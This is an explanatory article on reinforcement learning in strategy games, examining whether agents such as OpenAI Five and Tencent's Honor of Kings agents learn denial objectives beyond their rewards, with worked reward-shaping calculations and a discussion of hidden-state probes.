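# Whether learned game agents internalise objectives, such as denying the enemy's, that no reward names

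## Reward, value and what "internalise" can mean

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment that returns numbers called rewards, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that its total reward tends to rise. Researchers have used this method to train agents for many strategy games, and the agents often do what good human players do. They contest territory, guard map objectives (places whose capture brings a team closer to winning), and practise denial, which means acting so that the opponent loses or fails to gain something useful. Designers rewarded some agents for denial, and other agents learned it from recordings of human games. In other cases neither explanation fits, and the agent seems to have learned denial from rewards that depended only on winning or losing.

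OpenAI (2018) described an example from Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five players, each controlling one "hero", try to destroy each other's base. Each team has a "safe lane", a route across the map where its heroes can collect gold at the least risk. OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, repeatedly gave up its own safe lane in exchange for control of the enemy's, which moved the fighting to the side that the enemy found harder to defend. The professional commentator Blitz said that he had learned this trade only after eight years of play, when a professional team told him about it. The trade reduces a team's income, so it makes sense only if the enemy suffers more. OpenAI Five had trained on no human games, so it cannot have copied the idea, which leaves the question of where a trained agent would get such a preference.

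### Reward, return and value

A game consists of states (everything about the position at one moment) and actions (the moves open to a player). After each action the agent receives a reward r, which may be zero. The return is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how quickly future rewards lose weight. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) sets γ to 1 for chess and Go, with a reward of +1 for a win, -1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end.

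The policy is the learned rule that turns what the agent has observed into an action. The value function V(s) is the agent's estimate of the return it can expect from state s if it keeps following its policy. Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. The difference Q(s, a) - V(s) is the advantage of the action, or how much better the action is than what the agent would do on average. In self-play the opponents are current or past copies of the agent, so the opposition improves as the agent does.

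Reward and value are easy to confuse, and much of the argument about game agents depends on distinguishing them. Designers choose the reward, while value is the agent's learned prediction of that reward. A state that gives no reward can still have a high value if rewarded states tend to follow it.

How does a result at the end of a game reach the estimates for states near its beginning? Many algorithms use the temporal-difference error:

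δ = r + γV(s') - V(s)

Here s' is the state that follows s. The first two terms are a new estimate of the value of s, made after one more step of experience, and δ is the difference between that estimate and the old one. The algorithm then moves V(s) a fraction α of the way towards the new estimate. Suppose an agent plays three games in a row, and in each it saves a castle, then besieges the enemy's base, then breaks the gate and wins. Only the win earns a reward, γ is 1, α is one half, and all values start at zero.

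| After game | V(castle saved) | V(siege) | V(gate broken) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

The first win changes only the estimated value of the last state. In the second game, the siege leads to a state that already has a positive value, so the siege gains value too. By the third game, the castle has also gained some value.

Many game agents learn a policy and a value function together, an arrangement Plaat describes as actor-critic. Training uses the value function (the critic) to score actions and shifts the policy (the actor) towards those that score well. After training, the policy can play without the critic. A trained agent may therefore defend castles because doing so raised its estimated chance of winning during training, without computing that chance while it plays.

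### A castle that no reward mentions

The next numbers are also invented. The reward is +1 for a win and -1 for a loss, with no discounting and no draws. If the agent wins with probability p, its value is

V = p × 1 + (1 - p) × (-1) = 2p - 1

The enemy is about to take a castle. If the agent keeps collecting gold, it wins 40 per cent of the time, so V = -0.20. If it contests the castle instead, it wins 48 per cent of the time, so V = -0.04. Contesting the castle raises V by 0.16, although the reward function has no term for castles.

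Suppose that the current policy contests half the time. The state before the choice is then worth -0.12, contesting has an advantage of +0.08, and ignoring has an advantage of -0.08. Training therefore makes contesting more likely, and after enough games the agent reliably gives up gold to keep a castle from the enemy. In this calculation the castle has only instrumental value, meaning that it matters because it leads to something else, although an onlooker would say that the agent cares about castles. If a rule change made castles useless, the two win probabilities would be equal and there would be no basis for the preference. If castles instead had terminal value for the agent, meaning that it pursued them for their own sake, it would still value them after the change.

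So a reward for winning alone can produce a preference for denial, but in practice several obstacles can keep training from finding it.

One is credit assignment, the problem of working out which of many actions led to a result. A Dota 2 game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five, which observed every fourth frame, made around 20,000 moves in it. OpenAI says chess games usually end before move 40 and Go games before move 150. Plaat notes that the final signal becomes less reliable as more steps separate an action from its reward, and the statistical remedy is a very large number of samples. In the castle example, someone who looked only at final results would need roughly 300 games of each kind before a gap between 40 and 48 per cent reached two standard errors, even for one decision with everything else held steady.

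If the only reward comes at the end of the game, discounting can leave the agent with almost no reason to walk to the castle. In the training run that OpenAI described, the discount factor γ started at 0.998, which halves the weight of a reward for every 46 seconds of delay. OpenAI raised it during the run to 0.9997, which gives a half-life of five minutes. If the castle comes under threat 20 minutes before the end of the game, the advantage of 0.16 shrinks to about two billionths under the first setting and to about 0.01 under the second.

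The agent must also encounter the event in training. Self-play pairs beginners with beginners, and if neither attacks a castle, neither learns to defend one. In OpenAI Five's first games, the heroes wandered aimlessly. OpenAI widened the agent's experience by randomising the health, speed and starting level of units. It also assigned heroes to lanes at random and penalised them for straying until some point in the game. That penalty was itself a temporary reward about territory, so an aid to exploration could also be a source of the behaviour under study.

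The figure of 48 per cent holds only against particular opponents, and in self-play the opponents keep changing. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that treating the other players as part of the environment is exact when they are frozen but fails when they are learning too. A castle that was worth contesting may therefore stop being worth it as the opposing copy of the agent learns.

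These obstacles slow learning but don't always prevent it. OpenAI trained an agent to play one-against-one Dota 2 with a reward that depended only on whether it won or lost. Training was about ten times slower than with the usual reward and stalled somewhat in the middle, but the agent reached the level of semi-professional players. Its TrueSkill rating was 70, compared with 90 for OpenAI's best one-against-one agent.

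### Rewards for more than the result

A reward given only for the final result is sparse. A shaped reward adds terms for intermediate events, so the agent gets feedback sooner after it acts. A reward is hardcoded when designers attach it in advance to a named event, directly or through a formula that implies it. An emergent objective is something the agent works towards even though no reward term names or implies it.

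The words "or implies" matter because of zero-sum rewards, in which each side's gains are subtracted from the other side's reward. A reward of +1 for winning and -1 for losing is already zero-sum. Subtracting the enemy's gains from a shaped reward can give the agent an incentive to deny the enemy resources, even if no term in the reward names denial. Suppose a reward gives one point per unit of gold. A manoeuvre that costs the agent's team 10 gold and the enemy 30 earns -10, so the agent learns to avoid it. If the enemy's points are subtracted, the same manoeuvre earns -10 + 30 = +20. OpenAI Five's reward, which consisted mostly of measures such as net worth and kills, included this kind of subtraction. The reward formula could therefore explain the trade of safe lanes, so the trade alone cannot count as evidence of an emergent objective.

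Shaping can also go wrong. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on each approach. Similarly, an agent that earns a bonus for every capture of the castle can collect more reward by letting the enemy take it and then winning it back.

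Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the form of extra reward that avoids such loops. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a score for every state, and pays the agent the change in that score:

F = γΦ(s') - Φ(s)

Their theorem is that adding F to the reward does not change the optimal policies. Over a game of T steps, the discounted F terms add up to γᵀΦ(final state) - Φ(first state), because each Φ value in between is added once and subtracted once. If Φ is zero in all final states, only -Φ(first state) remains, which the agent's behaviour cannot affect. Every V(s) and every Q(s, a) falls by Φ(s), so the advantages do not change.

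Let the potential Φ be 0.1 while the team holds the castle and 0 otherwise, with γ at 1. A team that loses the castle for good receives −0.1 immediately, while a team that keeps it receives −0.1 at the end, when the potential drops to zero. The totals match, so contesting remains better by the same 0.16, and the castle is no more worth having than before, even though the reward now includes a term for it. The shaping changes only the timing of the reward. Losing the castle now produces a signal on the step where it happens, thousands of steps before the result.

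The guarantee has conditions:

- The potential must depend on the state alone.
- It must be zero where the game ends. Otherwise a winning end state and a losing one could carry different potentials, and the shaping would amount to a new reward for the result.
- Without discounting, play must be certain to reach an end state whatever the policy, as Klassen sets out.
- The early proofs also assume that a state's potential does not change, a limitation that Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, single out.

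Ng and colleagues also showed that the form is necessary. Unless the designer can assume more about the environment, any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal in some environment.

All of this concerns the optimal policy, but training may stop well short of it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) stress that the effect of potential-based shaping in practice depends on the agent's initial Q-values and the external rewards, which together determine whether shaping can guide its exploration. Two agents with the same optimal policy can therefore end training with different habits; for example, only one may have learned about castles.

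Strategy games also have more than one learner, so a single best policy may not exist. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the single-agent proofs to this setting. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, and that other forms can change it. Neither result determines which equilibrium the players will learn, as Garrido-Merchán emphasises. This matters for denial because two equilibria of a zero-sum game give a player the same expected result, but one may involve far more fighting over castles than the other. A shaping term could make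 training more likely to reach that equilibrium while meeting every condition of the theorem.

### Three strengths of "internalise"

People who say that an agent has internalised an objective may mean quite different things, and the evidence that would support them differs accordingly.

The weakest claim is that the agent behaves in a way that denies its opponent's objectives. Records of play can establish this, preferably with counts of how often the agent gives something up to deprive its opponent, but they don't show where the behaviour came from. In "creep blocking", for example, a hero stands in the way of its own side's computer-controlled soldiers to slow their advance. OpenAI's one-against-one agent learned this from a reward written for it, but a later two-against-two agent learned it with no such reward. A spectator could not have told from their play which agent had been rewarded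 for it. Separating the explanations requires looking at the reward and, better, comparing agents trained with and without the reward term suspected of causing the behaviour.

A stronger claim is that the agent represents the objective and uses that representation to choose its actions. Researchers look for the representation with a probe, a small model trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity, such as which castle the agent will attack in the next minute. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. If the heroes are already marching north, almost any record of their positions will predict an attack in the north. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers need an intervention, a deliberate change to the internal activity. If they overwrite the pattern for the northern castle with the pattern for the southern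 one and the heroes turn round, the representation helps to cause the behaviour. Even then, the representation may stand only for a step towards winning.

The strongest claim is that the agent pursues denial even where denial no longer helps it to win. Normal play cannot test this, because there denial does help it to win, so a researcher has to change the environment. In the castle example, the researcher could rewrite the rules so that the agent wins 48 per cent of its games whether or not it contests the castle. A stronger test would make contesting lower its chances. An agent that still goes for the castle under these rules is pursuing something other than victory. The keys-and-chests experiment, in which agents kept collecting more keys than they could use, has this design.

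Persistence of that kind could have explanations other than an internalised objective. Training may have left the agent with a fixed routine, such as "walk north when the alarm sounds", that happens to end at a castle. Moving the castle or blocking the usual road would help to distinguish a routine from a goal, since an agent with the castle as its goal should find another way there. The agent may also be unable to detect that the rules have changed, in which case its behaviour reflects an outdated estimate of what wins games. Giving it a clear cue about the new rules, or training it further under them, would show whether the preference then fades.

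The same three questions apply to every agent discussed below. What was the agent rewarded for, by name or through a formula? What did it do, or what did its network represent? Which rival explanation still fits? The reward may already have implied the behaviour, the agent may have picked up a habit from human play, or the behaviour may be a routine that only looks like the pursuit of a goal.

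## OpenAI Five: which objectives its reward contained

OpenAI Five gave up its own safe lane to take the enemy's, which looks like a deliberate attempt to deprive an opponent of resources. OpenAI published the agent's reward weights, so we can calculate how much of this behaviour the reward already encouraged.

In Dota 2, two teams have bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each base contains a building called the ancient, and a team wins by destroying the other team's ancient. Three lanes connect the bases. Towers defend each lane, from tier one (the outermost) to tier three, and the barracks stand behind them. Two tier-four towers guard the ancient itself. Small computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march down the lanes and attack any enemies they meet. A hero that strikes the final blow on an enemy creep (a "last hit") earns gold, which buys items. Heroes near a dying enemy creep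 gain experience, which improves their abilities. A hero can also kill a weakened creep on its own side (a "deny") so that the enemy gets less from it. Roshan, a powerful neutral monster, lives away from the lanes. The team that kills him can pick up the Aegis, an item that revives its carrier after death.

OpenAI began with the one-against-one version of the game. Its agent beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 in August 2017 (OpenAI, *More on Dota 2*, 2017). OpenAI Five, the five-hero system, was beating amateur teams by June 2018. In August it won two of three games against a team that included four players with professional experience (OpenAI, 2018). Later that month it lost twice to stronger players at The International, the game's main annual tournament. OpenAI kept training it, for a total of about 45,000 years of self-play (OpenAI, 2019), and on 13 April 2019 it beat the reigning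 world champions, OG, 2–0.

### The list of rewards

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) gives the fullest account of the system. The team wrote the reward function at the start of the project, based on its members' familiarity with the game, and later made only minor changes. The only human data in the system were statistics on which items people buy, which OpenAI used to vary the heroes' purchases during training. But human opinion about what matters in Dota 2 still influenced the agent, because people chose what to reward.

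These are the main entries:

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero |
| Destroying a tower of tier 1, 2, 3 or 4 | 2.25, 3, 4.5 or 2.25 | Every hero |
| Gaining the Aegis | 5 | Every hero |
| Losing the team's courier, which carries items | -2 | Every hero |
| Dying | -1 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | -0.6 | That hero |
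| Last hit | -0.16 | That hero |
| Deny | 0.15 | That hero |
| Each unit of gold gained | 0.006 | That hero |
| Each unit of experience gained | 0.002 | That hero |
| Each second outside an assigned lane | -0.15 | That hero |

Kills and last hits have negative numbers because both bring so much gold and experience that OpenAI reduced their total reward. The total for a last hit was still about 0.4. Smaller terms covered changes in a hero's health and mana (the energy that powers its spells).

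Several map objectives had hardcoded rewards, and so did denial in the narrow sense of killing one's own creeps. The reward table has no row for wards, runes, creep blocking or control of the enemy's safe lane.

Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping but note that the method's guarantees don't apply. Nothing cancelled the intermediate rewards at the end of the game, so OpenAI Five earned more for losing after destroying six towers than for losing after destroying none. An agent maximising this reward could therefore accept a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for destroying more towers.

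### Sharing, shrinking and discounting

Three adjustments determined what an entry in the list was worth to a particular hero at a particular moment.

OpenAI called one of them team spirit. If ρᵢ is the reward that hero i earned and ρ̄ is the average over its team, the hero received

rᵢ = (1 - τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

τ set how much of its reward each hero shared with its team, from none at 0 to an equal split among all five heroes at 1. Berner and colleagues raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over the run, starting low because early in training a hero learns basic skills faster if the reward reflects its own actions.

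OpenAI also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6^(t/10), where t is the number of minutes played, because heroes grow so strong during a game that late fights and farming would otherwise produce most of the reward. The reward for destroying a barracks fell from 6 at the start of the game to about 1.3 after half an hour, while the reward for winning stayed at 5. A barracks was therefore worth more than a win only in the first three and a half minutes, long before a team could normally reach one.

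The remaining adjustment was the discount factor γ, which Berner and colleagues express as a horizon, H = Δt/(1 - γ), where Δt is the 0.133 seconds between decisions. A reward H seconds away counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. They lengthened the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds during OpenAI Five's training. They also trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch in the final version of the environment. Rerun's horizon never exceeded 360 seconds, yet it won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five. With a 360-second horizon, a win 20 minutes away adds about 0.18 to a hero's value estimate, as much as 30 gold collected at the start of the game. Rerun's early decisions about territory must have depended far more on the intermediate rewards than on the distant result.

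The agents could still learn from consequences several minutes away. Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a 180-second horizon and trained it further with longer ones. Its win rate rose, and horizons of up to 6 to 12 minutes still helped.

### How the subtraction rewards denial

OpenAI made the reward zero-sum by subtracting the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward. It said this was to prevent "positive-sum situations", in which both teams could collect reward without really competing. The subtraction also meant that a hero gained by denying reward to the enemy heroes.

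The formula rewards defending a tower, although no row in the table does. Suppose the enemy destroys one of the agent's tier-one towers. Each enemy hero earns 2.25, so the enemy average is 2.25 and each of the agent's heroes loses that amount. Heroes earn two-thirds of a building's reward gradually as it loses health and the last third when it falls, so when the tower is at half health, the agent's heroes have each lost 0.75. If they drive the attackers away for good, each avoids losing another 1.5, half of it for the tower's remaining health and half for its fall. After ten minutes of play, the amount saved is 0.9.

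Defenders benefit from saving a tower even temporarily. A tier-one tower that falls after ten minutes lowers each defender's reward by 1.35, but one that falls after twenty lowers it by 0.81. Attackers have the opposite incentive because they receive more reward for taking the tower early.

The same calculation works for gold. If the agent prevents one enemy hero from gaining 100 gold, that hero misses a reward of 0.6. The enemy average falls by 0.12, so each of the agent's heroes is 0.12 better off, or 0.072 after ten minutes. How this compares with earning the gold depends on team spirit. At the start of a game, the amounts are:

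| Team spirit τ | Reward to a hero for earning 100 gold | Reward to each hero for keeping 100 gold from an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

When team spirit (τ) is 0, a hero choosing between collecting gold and denying gold to the enemy should collect it unless it can deny the enemy five times as much. When τ is 1, the hero should be indifferent between earning a sum and denying the same sum. As OpenAI raised team spirit, denial became more attractive relative to farming, although the weight on denies stayed the same.

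The subtraction may also have mattered more than the named reward for a deny. At full team spirit, the 0.15 reward for killing one's own creep comes to 0.03 per hero. Preventing the enemy from getting the last hit, worth about 0.4 in total, comes to up to 0.08 per hero, though the true figure is somewhat lower because the enemy still gains some experience from a denied creep. Most of the incentive would therefore have remained if the "deny" row had been removed from the table.

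The formula did not reward every way of hurting an opponent. Heroes kept the reward for gold even after spending or losing it, so the gold term gave an incentive to prevent an enemy from collecting gold, but not to make it lose gold it already held.

### Runes and lanes

Berner and colleagues caution that OpenAI Five's style is hard to analyse rigorously and that the shaped reward probably influenced it. Knowing the reward's weights makes it possible to sort the reported behaviours by how much of each the reward explains.

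The reward almost fully explains why the agents steal bounty runes, which are pickups that give gold. According to OpenAI, after several days of training the heroes consistently tried to take these runes from their opponents. The reward table has no row for runes, but it has one for gold. At full team spirit, a rune worth 100 gold earns each hero 0.12. If the enemy would otherwise have taken the rune, stealing it also avoids a 0.12 deduction for the enemy's reward, so it is worth twice as much as a rune that nobody else could reach.

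Trading safe lanes is more complicated because it involves a sacrifice. OpenAI described a general version in which the agent gave up gold from farming to gain control of the map, since gathering the heroes to attack towers takes time. The reward weights make this trade worthwhile. Destroying a tier-one tower gives the five heroes a total reward of 11.25, the same reward as 1,875 gold, and brings gold as well. Because the enemy's reward is subtracted from the agent's, the agent also benefits from any income the enemy loses when its safe lane becomes dangerous.

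A Reddit question-and-answer session in April 2019 offers a further sign that towers mattered here. The OpenAI developer nadipity wrote that test teams had noticed that the agent played differently as Radiant and as Dire, the game's two sides. As Dire, it put too much priority on the outer tower in Radiant's safe lane. That tower is in the lane the agent had been trading for, and destroying it earned a hardcoded reward.

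The trade is still a nontrivial result, because no one told the agent that giving up one lane for another would help, and it had to find a plan whose losses came before its gains. FakePsyho, another developer in the session with nadipity, was surprised that the agent learned to move heroes around the map early in the game despite the immediate loss of reward. The plan was emergent, but the reward already implied its objective, which was to improve the team's income and towers relative to the enemy's.

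Imitation is ruled out, but the rules the agent trained under could instead explain some of its aggression. Until August 2018, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, whereas in the normal game each team shares one vulnerable courier. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) attributes the agent's high-pressure style to the extra couriers, which kept bringing healing items so that heroes could continue attacks when they would normally have had to retreat. A spectator might have attributed these attacks to a strong preference for holding enemy territory, when they depended partly on the unusual supply of healing items.

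### Wards, razes and blocked creeps

Wards are items that a player places on the map to watch an area. Scripts written by OpenAI bought them, and the agent decided only when and where to use them. The reward table has no row for wards, so placing them well might suggest that the agent had come to value information about the enemy. However, it sometimes put four in the same place. nadipity explained that heroes often used an unwanted item immediately, especially if they had no room for something better. On that account, the agent was placing wards to make room for other items.

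An earlier fault in warding had a different cause. When OpenAI first trained warding, the same part of the network chose where a hero walked and where it placed a ward, and wards tended to land in the direction of travel. OpenAI suspected that most of the shared part's capacity was going to movement, and split it into two copies. In 2019, FakePsyho still described warding as much worse than expected. Wards are therefore poor evidence of an objective, even though a well-placed one could look planned to a spectator.

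Blocking creep camps is a similar case. Neutral creeps live in camps away from the lanes and reappear at intervals, and a player can stop them from reappearing by keeping a unit or a ward in the camp. Doing this to the enemy's camps denies the enemy gold, which the subtraction would reward. But training may not find a tactic that is rewarded only by implication, and nadipity said it was unclear whether the agent understood the rules of blocking a camp.

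The one-against-one agent provides a better possible example of denial that its designers did not intend. It was rewarded for winning and for basic measures such as health and last hits. In August 2017 the professional player Sumail noticed that it cast razes, a damaging spell, from outside its opponent's vision. OpenAI traced this to a mechanic the team "hadn't known about". An item called the magic wand stores charges that restore its owner's health, and it gains a charge when an enemy casts a spell in view. By casting unseen, the agent kept its opponent from gaining the charge.

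The timing supports that explanation. On the Monday of that week, the professional Pajkatt had beaten the agent by buying an early wand, which it had never faced in training. OpenAI then added his choice of items to the training games, and Sumail made his observation on the Thursday. But casting from out of sight has other advantages, such as giving the opponent less warning, and OpenAI did not report comparing agents trained with and without wands. If the wand was the reason, no designer could have named this form of denial in advance. The reward still gave the agent a reason to deny healing, because an opponent who cannot heal is easier to beat.

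Creep blocking gives the clearest comparison between an agent with a specific reward and one without. A hero blocks its own creeps to slow them down, so that they meet the enemy's creeps closer to its own tower, where it can collect last hits more safely. OpenAI trained the one-against-one agent to block separately, with a specific reward, because blocking happens before the opponent appears. The two-against-two model, which a team member left training while he was on holiday, had no such reward.

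That result shows that the agent can learn to block without a dedicated reward, but not that blocking is an objective in its own right. The agent probably blocks because doing so leads to a better position, which brings gold and experience, both of which OpenAI normally rewarded. The evidence is also only an anecdote, since OpenAI did not report how often the agent blocked, or any test of whether it would stop if blocking lost its benefit.

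### Roshan and the five-hero group

Agents can also fail to pursue an objective that their reward does name, as happened with Roshan. Gaining the Aegis from Roshan earned 5 for every hero, nominally as much as winning, yet the agents avoided him. Early in training the heroes were too weak to survive the fight. Berner and colleagues write that by the time the heroes were strong enough, the agents had already learned never to approach him.

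OpenAI solved this by randomising Roshan's health in training games between zero and its full value, so that in some games a weak team could kill him and discover the reward. His later prominence in the agent's play therefore depended on both the reward and a change to the environment that made the reward reachable.

The agent seems to have pursued Roshan too much. After its loss to the professional team paiN Gaming in August 2018, The Verge (2018) described an "unusual fixation" with Roshan. Repeated attempts on him sometimes gave important heroes an extra life, and at other times left the agent's own territory undefended. The published weights offer a simpler explanation than the agent pursuing Roshan for his own sake. After 20 minutes, the Aegis earned each hero 1.8, more than any single tower did at that time, and taking it also prevented the enemy from earning the same amount. If similar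 weights applied in 2018, an agent could neglect its defences for Roshan simply because the reward overvalued him.

At one stage the agents also settled on gathering all five heroes in a single lane and fighting whoever came towards them. This brought more reward in the short term but gave up the territory and resources of the other lanes. Berner and colleagues call this a local minimum, meaning a strategy that small changes make worse even though a very different one would be better.

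The lane assignments described earlier were OpenAI's response. At a penalty of 0.15 per second, a hero lost 9 points for a minute in the wrong lane, nearly twice the reward for winning, before team spirit spread the loss. Some of the agent's tendency to spread over the map could therefore have come from a rule about where to stand. OpenAI later trained agents with and without the assignments and found that the assignments provided little benefit, but that comparison measured skill in early training, not whether the two sets of agents used the map in the same way.

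### Training on the result alone

The most direct way to test whether agents learn denial without a specific reward for it is to train them without the reward table. OpenAI did this for the one-against-one game, and, as described earlier, training was slow but the result was respectable. In April 2019 nadipity said that the team had not yet tried it with five heroes. Berner and colleagues later reported such a run.

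The five-hero agent whose reward depended only on winning or losing reached a TrueSkill rating of 155. On this scale, an agent that acts at random scores 0, and a lead of about 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80 per cent of games. OpenAI's hand-written bot, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, scored about 100, and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG scored 254. Rewarding only the outcome of the game was therefore enough to teach competent five-against-five play, though far below the champions' level, and it needed much more experience than training with the shaped reward.

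OpenAI also had to lengthen the horizon, from 180 seconds in the shaped comparison to one hour in this run. A win 20 minutes away keeps about 72 per cent of its weight with a one-hour horizon, but only about 0.1 per cent with a 180-second one. The longer horizon made learning from the result possible, but it also means the two runs differed in more than their rewards.

Berner and colleagues watched some of the games and saw that the agent played less effectively at the beginning than later on, when it had learned to coordinate its fights. This is roughly what one would expect from the credit assignment problem, since actions near the end are more clearly connected to the result.

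OpenAI did not report the important measurements of denial for either run, namely how often the agents denied creeps, stole runes, contested the enemy's safe lane or fought over Roshan. The rules require an agent to destroy towers on the way to the ancient, so destroying them to beat the scripted bot shows only that the agent can attack. If the five-hero agent had also traded safe lanes, the shaped reward would not have been needed to explain the trade. The agents for Generals.io, a simpler strategy game, later allowed a closer comparison of this kind.

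A team member discovered by accident, while debugging, that the shaped reward and winning were not quite the same target. With 128 of the network's learned parameters set to zero, the agent won about 55 per cent of its games against the unaltered version, but its shaped reward stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues believe that training missed this improvement because the learning algorithm followed the shaped reward, which the change barely affected. Changing the same parameters in other, random directions always made the agent worse, and the team could not say why zero was special.

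A gain from 50 to 55 per cent is modest, and the explanation remains a conjecture, though it fits how the reward was built. OpenAI wanted an agent that maximised its chance of winning, but trained one to maximise a score based on things people associate with winning. When such an agent guards a tower, it may do so because the tower helps it win or because the tower carries 2.25 points, and in ordinary games these two reasons rarely lead to different behaviour.

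### Tencent's version in Honor of Kings

Tencent went further in building human categories into an agent. Its game *Honor of Kings* is in the same genre as Dota 2 but has a smaller map, fewer hero skills and usually shorter matches, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025). Ye and colleagues trained agents that could play 40 heroes, compared with OpenAI Five's 17, in *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The agents won 40 of 42 matches against professionals and 97.7 per cent of 642,047 matches against highly ranked public players.

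These agents did not learn a single estimate of future reward. Ye and colleagues divided the value function into five parts, partly on the advice of game experts: farming; kills, deaths and assists; damage; attacks on buildings; and winning. Each part predicted the future reward in its own category, and the total was a weighted sum:

V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + w₃V₃ + w₄V₄ + w₅V₅

Several map objectives had their own rewards. A hero earned 1.5 for the bonus from killing the overlord, a neutral monster, 1 for attacking towers and 2.5 for destroying the enemy's home base. It also earned 0.3 for exposing an invisible enemy, so these rewards directly encouraged gaining information about the opponent, for which OpenAI had given no separate reward.

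Agents trained with a split value function earned higher ratings than agents trained with the single estimate that OpenAI had used. The split also makes it harder to search for learned objectives inside the network. A researcher who found an internal signal that rose before attacks on towers might take it as evidence that the agent had formed its own goal, but the designers of this system had built in an output to produce such a signal. The agent did not need that output during matches, because Ye and colleagues used the value function only in training.

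Hand-written reward categories did not make Tencent's agents play entirely like humans. Human teams commonly open by sending different types of hero to the top, middle and bottom lanes, which the agents seldom did. A professional coach called the way they allocated resources "a bit weird but effective". After his team tried parts of the agents' style, he reported slightly higher gold and experience in some phases of the game. The agents were rewarded for particular resources and buildings, but they found their own way of dividing the map to get them.

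## OpenAI Five: what its hidden state predicts about coming objectives

OpenAI Five's reward gave the agent reasons to attack some towers and defend others, but it does not show how far ahead the agent prepared to do so. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small extra networks to predict from the agent's hidden state which buildings would soon fall. They concluded that the agent planned for objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. The networks' predictions were often right, but planning by the agent is only one possible explanation for their accuracy.

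### Two seconds of training, minutes of play

The main part of OpenAI Five is a recurrent network with 4,096 units. It carries a set of numbers, called its hidden state, through the whole game and updates them at each step by combining them with the latest observation. A separate copy of the network, with its own hidden state, controls each of the five heroes.

During training, OpenAI Five's recurrent network learned by tracing each error back through the earlier steps that contributed to it, but OpenAI limited the tracing to 16 steps, or about 2.1 seconds of play. If a hero's network stored something useful a minute before an attack, the outcome of the attack could not directly reinforce storing it. Yet the agent carried out manoeuvres that lasted minutes. Researchers had developed hierarchical reinforcement learning for problems like this. It lets an agent choose among routines made up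 of many actions. OpenAI Five had no such routines, and Raiman and colleagues asked what had replaced them. They hypothesised that the hidden state was one of the only mechanisms that could keep behaviour consistent over longer periods, so it should contain information about future plans.

Two other mechanisms make this less puzzling. One is the value function, which passes information about distant results back to earlier situations however short the window is, as in the castle example. The other is the observation, which describes the game in about 16,000 numbers at every step. A hero halfway to a tower with four teammates beside it does not need to remember a plan to keep walking, so a policy that only reacts to the current observation could produce a long and consistent attack.

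### How the decoders work

Raiman and colleagues called their extra networks hidden state decoders. Each is a probe that makes a prediction from a hero's hidden state. Some decoders predicted whether the hero would soon help destroy a particular enemy building (a "team objective"). Others predicted whether the enemy would destroy one of the agent's buildings (an "enemy objective"). There were also decoders for where a hero would go, its future gold, and its coming kills and deaths.

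To train a decoder, the researchers needed a label for every moment of play. For an event such as the fall of a tower, they used

yₜ = max(γyₜ₊₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise. The label is therefore 1 just before the event and shrinks by a factor of γ for each step further back. They set this γ to 1 - 1/900. With 0.133 seconds between steps, the labels come to:

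| Seconds until the event | Label |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 |
| 30 | 0.78 |
| 60 | 0.61 |
| 90 | 0.47 |
| 120 | 0.37 |

Training data came in slices of 256 steps, or 34 seconds, and a slice that ended before the tower fell did not show the event. As in value learning, the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice served as the label there, and the formula carried it back through the earlier steps. Suppose a tower will fall in 60 seconds and the current slice ends in 20. At the end of the slice the event is 40 seconds away, so an accurate decoder outputs 0.72. Discounting that over 20 seconds gives 0.61, the same label that the full 60 seconds of data would give. For quantities that add up, such as gold, the rule was yₜ = γyₜ₊₁ + xₜ, which is how an agent's return accumulates.

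Berner and colleagues warn that the building predictions are not calibrated probabilities, because an output of 0.61 can mean either that a tower will certainly fall in a minute or that it has a 61 per cent chance of falling immediately.

Training the building decoders did not change the agent, because corrections for the decoders' errors were blocked from passing into the recurrent network. Any information about towers in the hidden state must therefore have come from the agent's ordinary training or directly from its observations.

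### The output for winning

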